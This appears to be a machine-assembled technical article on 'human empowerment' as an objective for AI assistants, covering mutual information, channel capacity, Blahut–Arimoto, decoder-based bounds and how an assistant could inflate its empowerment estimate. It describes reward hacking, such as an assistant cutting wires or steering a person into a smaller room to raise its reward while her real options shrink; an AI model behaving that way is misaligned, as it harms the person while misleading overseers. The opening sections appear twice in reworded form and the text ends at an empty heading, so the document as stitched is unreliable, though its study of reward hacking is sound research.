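# Can an AI Assistant Inflate Its Own Estimate of Human Empowerment?

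## Human empowerment, and what counts as inflating an estimate of it

Human empowerment is a measure of how far a person's actions determine what happens next. It comes from information theory and is usually measured in bits. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have proposed it as an objective for robots and AI assistants. The assistant acts so that more of the future depends on what the person chooses to do, rather than working out what the person wants and bringing it about. Nobody can compute empowerment outside small, fully known environments, so in practice the assistant's reward comes from a learned estimate. Training on this estimate may produce behaviour that raises it without benefiting the person. Telling whether this has happened requires a definition of true empowerment, and two are in common use.

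### Information, capacity and a panel of eight buttons

Suppose a person faces a panel of eight buttons, and each button lights a different lamp. She presses at random, each button with probability 1/8. An observer who has not yet looked at the lamps has eight equally likely possibilities to choose between, which amounts to log2 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. The lamps remove all of it. Mutual information is the size of this reduction:

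I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is the state that follows it. The entropy H(A) = −Σ p log p, summed over all actions, is the uncertainty about the action beforehand, and H(A | S′) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees S′. The difference H(A) − H(A | S′) also equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), which is the variety in outcomes minus the part due to chance.

Now suppose an assistant controls the wiring and disconnects four of the buttons. Five outcomes remain, four lamps and darkness. With random pressing, the lamps stay dark half the time, which leaves the observer with four equally likely buttons, or 2 bits of uncertainty. A lit lamp leaves no uncertainty, so the average is 1 bit, and the mutual information falls from 3 bits to 2.

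The figure of 2 bits depends on how often she presses each button. If she gave each live button a probability of 1/5 and spread the last fifth over the four dead ones, all five outcomes would be equally likely. The mutual information would then be log2 5, about 2.32 bits, which is the most that five outcomes can carry. The maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing the input is called the channel capacity. Communication engineers use it for the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably.

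In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a general measure of control called empowerment, defined as the capacity of the "channel" from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) surveys the first eight years of work. The original hope was for one measure that would apply to a bacterium near sugar, a chimpanzee's social rank and money in a bank account, without reference to any particular goal. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, which is why the panel gives log2 8 and log2 5. Chance lowers it. For example, if all eight buttons work but one press in ten lights one of the other seven lamps at random, the capacity is about 2.25 bits.

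Capacity concerns what an agent could do. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call it potential empowerment and distinguish it from effective empowerment, the mutual information that an agent's particular behaviour actually produces. They credit the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy and justifiably criticize recent papers for not always keeping the two apart. In their example, a hiker seeking potential empowerment climbs to the summit, from which every trail is open, and stays there. A hiker seeking effective empowerment walks down one trail or another, so that where it ends up depends on what it chose. Ji and colleagues define both quantities over skills (whole patterns of behaviour that a hidden variable selects) rather than single actions, but single presses are enough for the panel. After the disconnection, the person's potential empowerment is 2.32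 bits, and if she presses at random, her effective empowerment is 2.0 bits.

Effective empowerment can be far below capacity even when nothing is wrong. A person who only ever wants lamp 3, and so always presses button 3, has zero effective empowerment on a perfect panel, because an observer already knows which lamp will light. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) make the general point in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the distribution of actions that achieves capacity is random, while rational pursuit of a goal tends towards fixed choices.

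The choice between the two quantities also changes which panel an assistant should provide. The half-dead panel has a higher capacity than the panel that misfires one time in ten, 2.32 bits to 2.25. But for a person who presses at random, the misfiring panel has the higher value, 2.25 bits to 2.0, because uniform pressing already achieves the misfiring panel's capacity. An assistant rewarded for capacity would cut four wires to get rid of a 10% fault, while one rewarded for the random-pressing value would leave the fault alone.

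### From a robot's own options to a person's

For about a decade, the agent in these studies mostly maximised its own empowerment. Researchers showed that this objective alone is enough to make an agent balance a simulated pole, since an upright pole can move in many directions and a fallen one in few. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that a robot choose its actions to keep a human's empowerment high, meaning the capacity between the human's actions and the human's later sensor readings.

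What makes this possible is that the robot's behaviour is part of the human's channel. The probability that a press of button 6 lights lamp 6 depends on what the assistant does with the wiring. Formally, one averages the dynamics of the environment over the assistant's policy:

p(s′ | s, a_human) = Σ π(a_assistant | s) · P(s′ | s, a_human, a_assistant)

with the sum running over the assistant's actions. Change the policy π and the person's channel changes with it, along with both kinds of empowerment.

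Salge and Polani simulated a human in a room where a laser barrier blocks the way. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. They mapped how human empowerment varies with the robot's position and found that it is highest where the robot shields the human from the laser. A robot that moves to increase human empowerment therefore steps into the beam and opens the passage, though nobody programmed it with the idea that humans like to walk through rooms. Human empowerment is low when the robot is right next to the human, where it would be in the way. Far from the human, the robot's position makes no difference, so the measure gives it no direction to move in. The robot is also drawn to the beam only when the human is close enough to the barrier to use the opening.

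Salge and Polani argue for the proposal on the grounds that rules such as Asimov's "do not harm a human" require a robot to understand the word "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute, whereas empowerment requires only a model of how actions lead to sensor readings. They present it as a heuristic and say explicitly that it is not a complete account of ethical robot behaviour.

Later authors put more weight on a related reason, that an assistant can widen a person's options without inferring their goals. The usual alternative is to learn the person's goals from behaviour or feedback and then pursue them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite arguments that people's goals change, that an observer cannot identify them uniquely, and that predictions of them remain uncertain however much data there is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note in their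 review of empowerment-based assistants built since 2020 that the objectives of these assistants contain no variable for the person's goal.

Estimating empowerment doesn't require a theory of what the person wants, but this simplifies the problem less than it may seem. Computing a person's potential empowerment requires a model of the environment, including the assistant. Computing their effective empowerment also requires knowing how they tend to act, or at least having many samples of their behavior.

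### The exact method and how far it reaches

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which two researchers published independently in 1972, is a standard way to compute capacity for small problems. It takes a table with the probability of every outcome for every action and searches for the distribution over actions that maximizes the mutual information.

The algorithm starts with any distribution that gives every action a nonzero probability, such as a uniform one, because an action that starts at zero stays there. For each action, it computes a score d, the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability after that action and its overall probability. Actions with distinctive consequences have high scores. The algorithm then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its score, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats with the new distribution. The average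 score in each round is the current value of the mutual information, and the algorithm stops when that value stops changing.

On the half-dead panel with uniform pressing, each live button has a score of log2(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits and each dead button log2(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. The average, 2.0 bits, is the effective empowerment of the random presser. The algorithm then multiplies each button's probability of 1/8 by 2 raised to its score, which gives each live button a weight of 1 and each dead one a weight of 1/4. The weights sum to 5, so the new probabilities are 1/5 for a live button and 1/20 for a dead one. Every score is now log2 5, or 2.32 bits, and the algorithm has converged. One update is enough because the panel involves no chance, whereas noisy channels usually take many.

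The method works very well within its range. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used it on 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and certified that the error was below 10⁻⁸ nats. An ordinary assistant falls outside that range for several reasons.

The first is the length of action sequences. A single action often changes little, so researchers usually measure empowerment over several steps and treat each whole sequence of actions as one input to the channel. In the first example Klyubin and his co-authors used, a maze, the agent has five actions and therefore 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, which comes to 3,125 for five steps and close to ten million for ten. Ten presses on the eight-button panel make more than a billion sequences, and the algorithm needs a table row for each. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes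 the usual workaround of keeping only a subset of the sequences, ideally those that contribute most to the capacity.

The outcomes are as hard to handle as the actions. The score d is a sum over all states that could follow. If the state is a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2^10,000 possible states, nearly all of which will never occur, and no one has a table of their probabilities. If the state is continuous, like the joint angles of a robot arm, the sum becomes an integral that one has to approximate by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) rejected sampling as requiring too much computation for robots that must compute while they act.

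For continuous states, estimating empowerment takes less computation if one assumes a simple form for the channel. *Changing the Environment* mentions this method, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a version of it. The method treats the effect of the actions on the future state as linear, and the actions and sensor noise as Gaussian. The capacity then follows from the classical water-filling formula, which divides a fixed total action strength among the independent directions in which the actions can push the state. The result is only as accurate as the linear approximation, so it would mean very little for a conversation or a shared document.

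With human empowerment, the table of outcome probabilities also depends on the assistant's policy, which training changes at every step. Even a correct table would therefore go out of date as soon as the assistant learned anything from it.

Ji and colleagues know of no work, as of October 2026, that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous environments. At scale, researchers instead maximise something close to effective empowerment, using estimators, which are procedures that turn samples of behaviour into a number without building the table. Some estimators train a decoder, a network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions given the resulting state. Others train a critic, a network that scores how well an action and a later state fit together. Either way, the assistant's reward is a number that depends on a neural network and the data used to train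 it.

### Where the chain can break

There are now four quantities to compare: the estimate, the true mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, the capacity, and what the person can attain. The assistant's reward is the estimate, but designers care about what the person can attain, so the question is how reliably a rise in each quantity means a rise in the next.

For one estimator the first links have a clean form. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives the following for a reward that comes from a decoder:

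average reward ≤ mutual information under the current behaviour ≤ capacity

The first relation holds for this estimator but fails for some others, and it becomes an equality when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. The second always holds, since capacity is by definition the maximum, and it becomes an equality when the behaviour achieves capacity. Belikov also assumes an agent that knows the probabilities of its own actions, whereas an assistant has to estimate the person's.

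Inflation here means a change in the assistant's policy that raises the estimate while the true mutual information stays the same or falls. Because the definition concerns changes, an inflated estimate can still be at or below the true value. For example, with the perfect panel and a person who presses at random, a decoder might have learned only half of its task. For four of the lamps, it assigns all probability to the correct button. For the other four, it spreads its probability evenly over all eight buttons. The estimate is the 3 bits of H(A) plus the average log2 probability that the decoder gives the correct button. That average is half of 0 plus half of −3, so the estimate is 1.5 bits, against a true value of 3.

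Now the assistant disconnects the four buttons whose lamps the decoder cannot tell apart, and the decoder learns that darkness means one of those four was pressed. The average becomes half of 0 plus half of −2, and the estimate rises to 2.0 bits, while the true mutual information drops from 3 bits to 2.0. An assistant trained on this estimate gets a higher reward for breaking half the panel, although the estimate never exceeded the true value.

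Conversely, an estimate can be wrong without being inflated. If it were 0.7 bits too high for every policy, the policies would still be ranked correctly and training would not suffer. A change in the estimate is also not inflation if it happens because someone improved the estimator while the assistant's behaviour stayed the same. Salge and Polani give an example of this kind for the robot's own empowerment. They mapped it in one room twice, using two different models of how the human there would walk, and got two different maps although nothing else in the simulation had changed. Salge and colleagues had already noted in 2013 that an agent computes an approximation of its empowerment, which a poor world model can skew. Such errors become inflation when the assistant's policy can move towards situations where the model overestimates empowerment, or underestimates it less. Reinforcement learning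 can find these situations because it strengthens whatever behaviour brought reward.

The other weak point is the link between information and attainment. To measure attainment, Heitzig and Potham list goals a person might have and take the probability that she would reach each one if she tried, discounted for delay. They raise these numbers to a power greater than one, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm, so a person who can attain any of k goals for certain gets log2 k bits. They object that capacity has no such clear interpretation.

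## Human empowerment, and what counts as inflating an estimate of it

Human empowerment is a measure of how far a person's actions determine what happens next. It is defined using information theory, the mathematics of sending and receiving signals, and is usually measured in bits. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have proposed it as an objective for robots and AI assistants. An assistant with this objective acts so that more of the future depends on the person's choices, rather than working out what the person wants and bringing it about. Nobody can compute empowerment outside small, fully known environments, so in practice the assistant's reward comes from a learned estimate. Training on an estimate may produce behaviour that raises the estimate without benefiting the person. Telling whether this has happened requires a definition of true empowerment, and two are in common use.

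### Information, capacity and a panel of eight buttons

Suppose a person faces a panel of eight buttons, and each button lights a different lamp. She presses at random, each button with probability 1/8. An observer who has not yet looked at the lamps has eight equally likely possibilities to choose between, which amounts to log2 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. The lamps remove all of it. Mutual information is the size of this reduction:

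I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is the state that follows it. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about the action beforehand, calculated as −Σ p log p over all actions, and H(A | S′) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen S′. The difference H(A) − H(A | S′) equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), which is the variety in what happens minus the part due to chance.

Now suppose an assistant controls the wiring and disconnects four of the buttons. Those buttons light nothing, so there are five possible outcomes: one of the four remaining lamps lights, or none does. If the buttons are pressed at random, no lamp lights half the time, and the observer then has 2 bits of uncertainty about which of the four dead buttons was pressed. Averaged over all presses, the uncertainty is 1 bit, so the mutual information falls from 3 bits to 2.

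The figure of 2 bits depends on how often she presses each button. If she pressed each live button with probability 1/5 and split the remaining 1/5 among the four dead ones, all five outcomes would be equally likely, and the mutual information would rise to log2 5, about 2.32 bits. That is the most possible with five outcomes. The maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing the input is called the channel capacity. In communication engineering, it is the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably.

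Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a general measure of control called empowerment, defined as the capacity of the "channel" from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) surveys the first eight years of work on it. The original hope was for a single measure that would fit a bacterium near sugar, a chimpanzee's social rank and money in a bank account, without mentioning any particular goal. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, which is why the panel gives log2 8 and log2 5. Noise lowers empowerment. If all eight buttons work but one press in ten lights one of the other seven lamps at random, the capacity falls from 3 bits to about 2.25.

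Capacity concerns what an agent could do. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this potential empowerment and distinguishes it from effective empowerment, the mutual information that a particular way of behaving produces. The paper credits the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy and notes that recent papers do not always make it. In its example, a hiker seeking potential empowerment climbs to the summit, where every trail is open, and stays there, while a hiker seeking effective empowerment walks down one of the trails, so that where they end up depends on their choice. The paper defines both quantities over skills, which are whole patterns of behaviour selected by a hidden variable, but single presses are enough for the panel. After the disconnection the person's potential empowerment is 2.32 bits, and if she presses at random her effective empowerment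 is 2.0 bits.

Effective empowerment can be far below capacity without anything being wrong. A person who only ever wants lamp 3, and always presses button 3, has an effective empowerment of zero even on a perfect panel, because an observer could already be certain which lamp would light. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) make the general point in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that achieving capacity means randomising over actions, while rationally pursuing a goal tends to lead to fixed choices.

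The choice between the two quantities also changes which panel an assistant should provide. The half-dead panel has a higher capacity than the panel that misfires one time in ten, 2.32 bits to 2.25. But for a person who presses at random, the misfiring panel gives higher effective empowerment, 2.25 bits to 2.0, because uniform pressing already achieves its capacity. An assistant rewarded for capacity would cut four wires if that got rid of the 10% fault, while one rewarded for this person's effective empowerment would leave the fault alone.

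### From a robot's own options to a person's

For about a decade, the agent in these studies mostly maximised its own empowerment. That objective alone can make a controller balance a simulated pendulum, because its pushes have the largest predictable effect when the pendulum is upright. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that a robot instead choose actions that keep the human's empowerment high, meaning the capacity between the human's actions and the human's later sensor readings.

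This is possible because the robot's behaviour is part of the human's channel. The probability that a press of button 6 lights lamp 6 depends on what the assistant does with the wiring. Formally, one averages the dynamics of the environment over the assistant's policy:

p(s′ | s, a_human) = Σ π(a_assistant | s) · P(s′ | s, a_human, a_assistant)

with the sum running over the assistant's actions. Change the policy π and the person's channel changes with it, along with both kinds of empowerment.

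Salge and Polani simulated a human in a room where a laser barrier blocks the way. A robot can block the beam without being harmed. They computed the human's empowerment for every position of the robot. It is highest where the robot shields the human from the laser, so a robot that moves towards higher values steps into the beam and opens the passage, even though the robot's objective does not specify that people like to cross rooms. Empowerment is low when the robot is right next to the human, where it would be in the way. When the robot is far from the human, its position makes no difference to empowerment, so the measure gives it no direction to move in. The robot is drawn to the beam only when the human is close enough to the barrier to use the opening.

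Salge and Polani make the proposal because empowerment does not depend on a robot understanding language. A rule such as Asimov's ban on harming humans requires a robot to understand "harm", a word whose meaning is open to argument even in court, whereas empowerment requires only a model of how actions lead to sensor readings. They present it as a heuristic and say explicitly that it is not a complete account of ethical robot behaviour.

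Later authors put more weight on a related reason, that the assistant does not need to infer the person's goals. The usual alternative is to learn those goals from behaviour or feedback and then pursue them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite arguments that people's goals change, that an observer cannot identify them, and that any prediction of them is unavoidably uncertain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues review the empowerment-based assistants built since 2020 and note that none has a variable for the person's goal in its objective.

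The assistant doesn't need a theory of what the person wants, but it still needs more information than it may seem. Computing the person's potential empowerment requires a model of the environment, including the assistant. Computing their effective empowerment also requires knowing how the person tends to act, or at least having many samples of their behavior.

### The exact method and how far it reaches

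A standard way to compute capacity for small problems is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. It needs a table with the probability of every outcome for every action, and it searches for the distribution over actions that maximizes the mutual information.

The algorithm starts with any distribution that gives every action some probability, such as a uniform one, because an action that starts with probability zero stays there. For each action it computes a score d, the average logarithm of the ratio between how likely an outcome is after this action and how likely it is overall. An action scores high if its consequences are distinctive. The algorithm then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its score, rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and repeats with the new distribution. The average score in each round is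 the current value of the information, and the algorithm stops when that value no longer changes.

On the half-dead panel with uniform pressing, each live button has a score of log2(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits and each dead button log2(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. The average is 2.0 bits, the effective empowerment of the random presser. Multiplying 1/8 by 2³ gives each live button a weight of 1, and multiplying 1/8 by 2¹ gives each dead one a weight of 1/4. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 5, gives new probabilities of 1/5 for a live button and 1/20 for a dead one. Every score is now log2 5, or 2.32 bits. The algorithm converges after one update because the panel involves no chance, whereas noisy channels usually take many rounds.

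The method is very accurate within its range. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used it on 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and certified every result to 10⁻⁸ nats. An ordinary assistant falls outside that range for several reasons.

Empowerment gets harder to compute as action sequences get longer. A single action often changes little, so empowerment studies usually look several steps ahead and treat each sequence of actions as one input to the channel. In the maze first used to test empowerment, the agent has five actions and therefore 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, which is 3,125 for five steps and close to ten million for ten. Ten presses on the eight-button panel make more than a billion sequences, and the algorithm needs a table row for each one. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a workaround, keeping only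 the sequences that contribute most to the capacity.

The outcomes are as hard to handle as the actions, because the score d is a sum over all states that could follow. If the state is a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible states, nearly all of which will never occur, and no one has a table of their probabilities. If the state is continuous, like the joint angles of a robot arm, the sum becomes an integral that one has to approximate by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) rejected this sampling because it required too much computation for robots that must compute while they act.

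For continuous states, assuming a simple form for the channel reduces the computation needed. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, treats the effect of the actions on the future state as linear and takes the actions and sensor noise to be Gaussian. It then computes the capacity with the water-filling method, which divides a fixed total action strength among the independent directions in which the actions can push the state. The result is only as accurate as the linear approximation, and it is hard to see what such an approximation would be for a conversation or a shared document.

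With human empowerment, the table of outcome probabilities also depends on the assistant's policy, which training changes at every step. Even a correct table would therefore go out of date as soon as the assistant learned anything from it.

Ji and colleagues know of no work, as of October 2026, that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous environments. At scale, researchers maximise something close to effective empowerment, using estimators, which are procedures that compute a number from samples of behaviour without building the table. Some researchers train a decoder, a network that takes the resulting state as input and assigns probabilities to the possible actions. Others train a critic, a network that scores how well an action and a later state fit together. In both cases, the assistant receives the estimate as its reward, and that estimate depends on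 a neural network and its training data.

### Where the chain can break

The assistant's reward is the estimate, while the designer presumably cares about what the person can attain. Between the two are the true mutual information under the person's actual behaviour and then the capacity. It therefore matters a good deal how well a rise in each quantity carries over to the next.

For one kind of estimator part of the row has a clean form. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives the following for a reward that comes from a decoder:

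average reward ≤ mutual information under the current behaviour ≤ capacity

Capacity is the maximum mutual information over all behaviours, so mutual information can never exceed it, and the two are equal when the behaviour achieves that maximum. The reward equals the mutual information when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. With this estimator the reward never exceeds the mutual information, but that isn't true of some other estimators. Belikov also considers an agent that knows the probabilities of its own actions, whereas an assistant has to estimate the person's.

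Inflation is a change in the assistant's policy that raises the estimate while the true mutual information stays the same or falls. It can happen even when the estimate is below the true value. For example, on the perfect panel with a person who presses at random, the decoder may have learned only half of its task. For four of the lamps, it assigns all probability to the correct button. For the other four, it spreads its probability evenly over all eight buttons. The estimate is H(A), which is 3 bits, plus the average log2 of the probability that the decoder gave to the correct button. That average is half of 0 plus half of −3, or −1.5, so the estimate is 1.5 bits, while the true value is 3 bits.

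Now the assistant disconnects the four buttons whose lamps the decoder cannot place, and the decoder learns that a dark panel means one of those four was pressed. The average becomes half of 0 plus half of −2, so the estimate rises to 2.0 bits, while the true mutual information falls from 3 bits to 2.0. An assistant that learns from this estimate gets a higher reward for breaking half the panel, even though the estimate never exceeded the true value.

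Conversely, an estimate can be wrong without any inflation. If it were 0.7 bits too high for every policy, the ranking of policies would still be correct and training would not suffer. Nor is it inflation if the estimate moves because somebody changed the estimator while the assistant's behaviour stayed the same. Salge and Polani show this for a robot's own empowerment. They computed the values for one room using two different models of how the human in it would walk, and got two different maps with the rest of the simulation unchanged. Salge and colleagues had noted in 2013 that an agent computes only an approximation of its empowerment, which a poor world model can skew. Such errors matter for inflation when they differ from one policy to another. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour brought reward, will then favour the policies for which empowerment is most overestimated.

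The other weak point is the gap between information and attainment. To measure attainment, Heitzig and Potham start from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal, they take the probability that she would reach it if she tried, discounted for delay. They raise these numbers to a power greater than one (they suggest squaring), which favours reliable success over a coin toss, then add them up and take the logarithm. A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty gets log2 k bits. They object that capacity has no clear interpretation of this kind.

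Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures. If a person usually attains whatever goal she pursues, an observer can read her goal off the outcome, and Fano's inequality, which ties the rate of correct guesses to information, then sets a minimum on how much the outcome reveals about the goal. The goal reaches the world only through her actions, so the outcome cannot reveal more about it than her actions put into the outcome. This gives

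floor from attainment ≤ information about her goal ≤ information from her actions ≤ capacity

and the direction matters. High attainment forces the capacity to be high. High capacity guarantees nothing about attainment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the shortfall can be total.

Suppose the person at the panel wants one of the eight lamps, each with equal probability, and presses its button. Four buttons are dead, so she succeeds half the time. The floor is 0.60 bits, the mutual information is 2.0 and the capacity is 2.32. The assistant now wires each dead button to a different flicker on a spare display, which nobody wants to see. The mutual information and the capacity both rise to 3.0 bits, but the floor stays at 0.60 and she still gets her lamp half the time. This is an objective gap, meaning a real rise in mutual information that does not help the person attain anything she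 wants. A perfect estimator would register the same rise, so better estimators would not remove the problem.

| Panel | Capacity (bits) | Information from her presses (bits) | How often she gets the lamp she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight buttons live | 3.00 | 3.00 | always |
| Four dead | 2.32 | 2.00 | 50% |
| Four dead, then wired to flickers | 3.00 | 3.00 | 50% |
| All live, one press in ten misfires | 2.25 | 2.25 | 90% |

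The misfiring panel has the lowest capacity of the four and is, for this person, the second best.

Both faults are instances of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people use it as a target. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a version of their floor for monitoring deployed systems but advise against using it as a training signal, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

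*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises this idea. A true reward r* represents what the designer prefers, a proxy r̂ approximates it, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected r̂. Reward hacking occurs when optimising r̂ leads to outcomes that are bad according to r*. In inflation, r̂ is the estimate and r* is the true mutual information, whereas in an objective gap, r̂ is the true mutual information and r* is what the person wants. Both can occur at once, and telling them apart requires measuring the true mutual information as well as the estimate and the person's success. In practice, this restricts clean tests to environments about as small as the panel.

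Marklund and colleagues' theorems do not apply directly to this setting, for two reasons. They assume that the reward depends only on the outcome, whereas mutual information depends on everything the person might have pressed, not just on which lamp lit. They also assume a fixed proxy, whereas a learned estimate changes as its network trains on data that the assistant's own policy produces. One qualitative point probably does carry over, which is that under their conditions random or simple behaviour is safe and the harm comes from competence at optimising the proxy. If inflation works the same way, a small experiment in which a weak policy fails to inflate the estimate gives little evidence about whether a stronger one would.

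## Decoder-based lower bounds: does maximising a lower bound prevent inflation?

Under certain conditions, the decoder reward in the panel examples never exceeds the true mutual information. This does not stop an assistant from raising the reward while the information falls, as happened with the half-dead panel. The bound still provides some guarantee, but its conditions are much easier to meet for a robot's own actions than for a person's.

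### The Barber–Agakov bound

Take a person in state s who chooses an action A, and let S+ be the state some steps later. The mutual information between the two is

I(A; S+ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S+, s)

The last entropy depends on the posterior p(a | s+, s), which is the probability of each action given the state that followed. Computing the posterior takes the full table of outcome probabilities, which is rarely available, so a decoder q(a | s+, s) stands in for it. For any action and outcome,

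log p(a | s+, s) = log q(a | s+, s) + log [p(a | s+, s) ÷ q(a | s+, s)]

Averaging both sides over the actions the person takes and the states that follow gives

I(A; S+ | s) = H(A | s) + E[log q(A | S+, s)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, here the true posterior and the decoder's. It is zero when the two agree and positive when they don't, provided the decoder's probabilities sum to one. Dropping it can therefore only lower the right-hand side:

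I(A; S+ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(A | S+, s)]

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) credits this inequality to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) also gives the gap as the average divergence from the true posterior to the decoder. The half-trained decoder on the perfect panel had a gap of 1.5 bits because the divergence was 3 bits on half of the presses and zero on the rest.

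The outcome probabilities enter the bound only through the average, so a sample of observed outcomes is enough to estimate the bound. Training the decoder is ordinary supervised learning. Given the states before and after an action, the decoder learns to assign that action a higher probability. The person's behaviour fixes the true information, so any increase in the average of log q narrows the gap between the bound and the true information by the same amount.

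### Action sequences and options

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, applied the bound to empowerment. Their agent observed images of small rooms and mazes and maximised its own empowerment over sequences of five actions. One network, the decoder, predicted the sequence from the starting and final states. Another, the source, learned to choose sequences that maximised the bound. This maximisation turns an estimate of effective empowerment into an approximation of capacity.

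Mohamed and Rezende tested the method in fixed environments with at most 400 states, where the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute empowerment exactly. They mapped the estimated and exact empowerment at every location, and the maps matched, with peaks at the centre of a large room and near the doors between two smaller ones. In the two-room environment, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. The estimates were therefore probably off by a constant or a scale factor, which would preserve the order of the locations, and that order determines where an agent goes. This is decent evidence that a well-trained decoder can rank places correctly in a small, unchanging environment. In the harder tests, where the agent walled off flowing lava or fled a predator, there were no exact values to compare with, so the only evidence was that the agent behaved sensibly.

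Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced fixed action sequences with options, which are ways of behaving that respond to what happens along the way and end when the agent chooses to stop. The algorithm draws an option at random from a known distribution, the agent follows it, and the decoder predicts from the final state which option was drawn. The reward is the log of the probability q that the decoder assigns to the drawn option, minus the log of the probability of drawing it. In one grid world there were 30 equally likely options, so the reward for a confident and correct prediction was log2 30, about 4.9 bits. The agent received this only if different options ended in recognisably different places.

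The estimate can come very close to the true value. In one test, the agent could change which two handwritten digits appeared on a screen, for a total of 100 combinations. After training, the estimate corresponded to 99.5 distinguishable states.

### What the bound guarantees when everything goes right

The argument for trusting the bound as a reward has four premises. First, the divergence is never negative, so the inequality holds for any assistant policy. Second, the average is over the current behaviour of the person and the assistant. Third, that average is computed exactly. Fourth, the entropy of the person's actions is known. If all four hold, the estimate cannot exceed the true value.

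The first premise is a theorem. Suppose for now that the others also hold. If training raises the reading from 1 bit to 2, the person now has at least 2 bits of true information. That is a real assurance, since no policy can leave her with less than the current reading. But the reading sets no upper limit on what she had before training, so she may have had more then.

Suppose a robot can guide a person to either of two rooms, where she presses buttons at random. Room A has eight buttons, each with a different effect on a lamp, so the true information is 3 bits. The decoder was trained on little data from this room and can tell from the lamp only which half of the buttons she used. It therefore gives the correct button a probability of 1/4, and the bound is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Room B has four buttons, which the decoder identifies perfectly, so the true information and the bound are both 2 bits.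 A robot trained to maximise the bound takes her from A to B, which doubles its reward but halves the number of buttons she has and lowers the true information by one bit.

That example is consistent with the inequality. The change in the reading equals the change in the true value minus the change in the gap. Here the true value fell by 1 bit and the gap fell by 2, so the reading rose by 1. Because the gap can't be negative, the person's loss is always smaller than the starting gap when the reading rises. The bound is therefore a good safeguard if the gap starts at 0.1 bits, but if it starts at 2 bits, she can lose nearly 2 bits while the reading rises.

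This matters in practice only if the gap varies between the situations an assistant can choose among, and it does. When Gregor and colleagues' agent reached a new state, the decoder had not yet learned to recognise the options that led there and probably guessed wrong, so the reward was low and the agent learned to stay away. They report that the algorithm did well in familiar regions but seemed to fail to push into new ones. An assistant with the same reward would have a reason to keep a person in places where the decoder is already accurate.

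The same paper by Gregor and colleagues gives an example that involves no decoder. In their grid world, a narrow corridor leads to an open square. Each cell in the square allows only left and right moves or only up and down moves, in a checkerboard pattern, and a wrong move sends the agent to a trap in the corner. Moves also fail at random. An agent that watches where it is can cross the square safely, while one that commits to a sequence of moves in advance soon loses track of its position and falls into the trap. Gregor and colleagues used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to compute the exact capacity over committed sequences of one to six moves. It was highest in the corridor and very low in the square, where it fell further for longer sequences. This capacity is a valid lower bound on capacity with feedback because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, the larger quantity maximises over a set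 of behaviours that includes committed sequences. Yet an agent that followed the bound would stay in the corridor, even though, according to Gregor and colleagues, its options in the square grow quadratically with the number of steps. An assistant that scored a person's position this way would steer her into the corridor too.

### The bias that Kwon found in Variational Intrinsic Control

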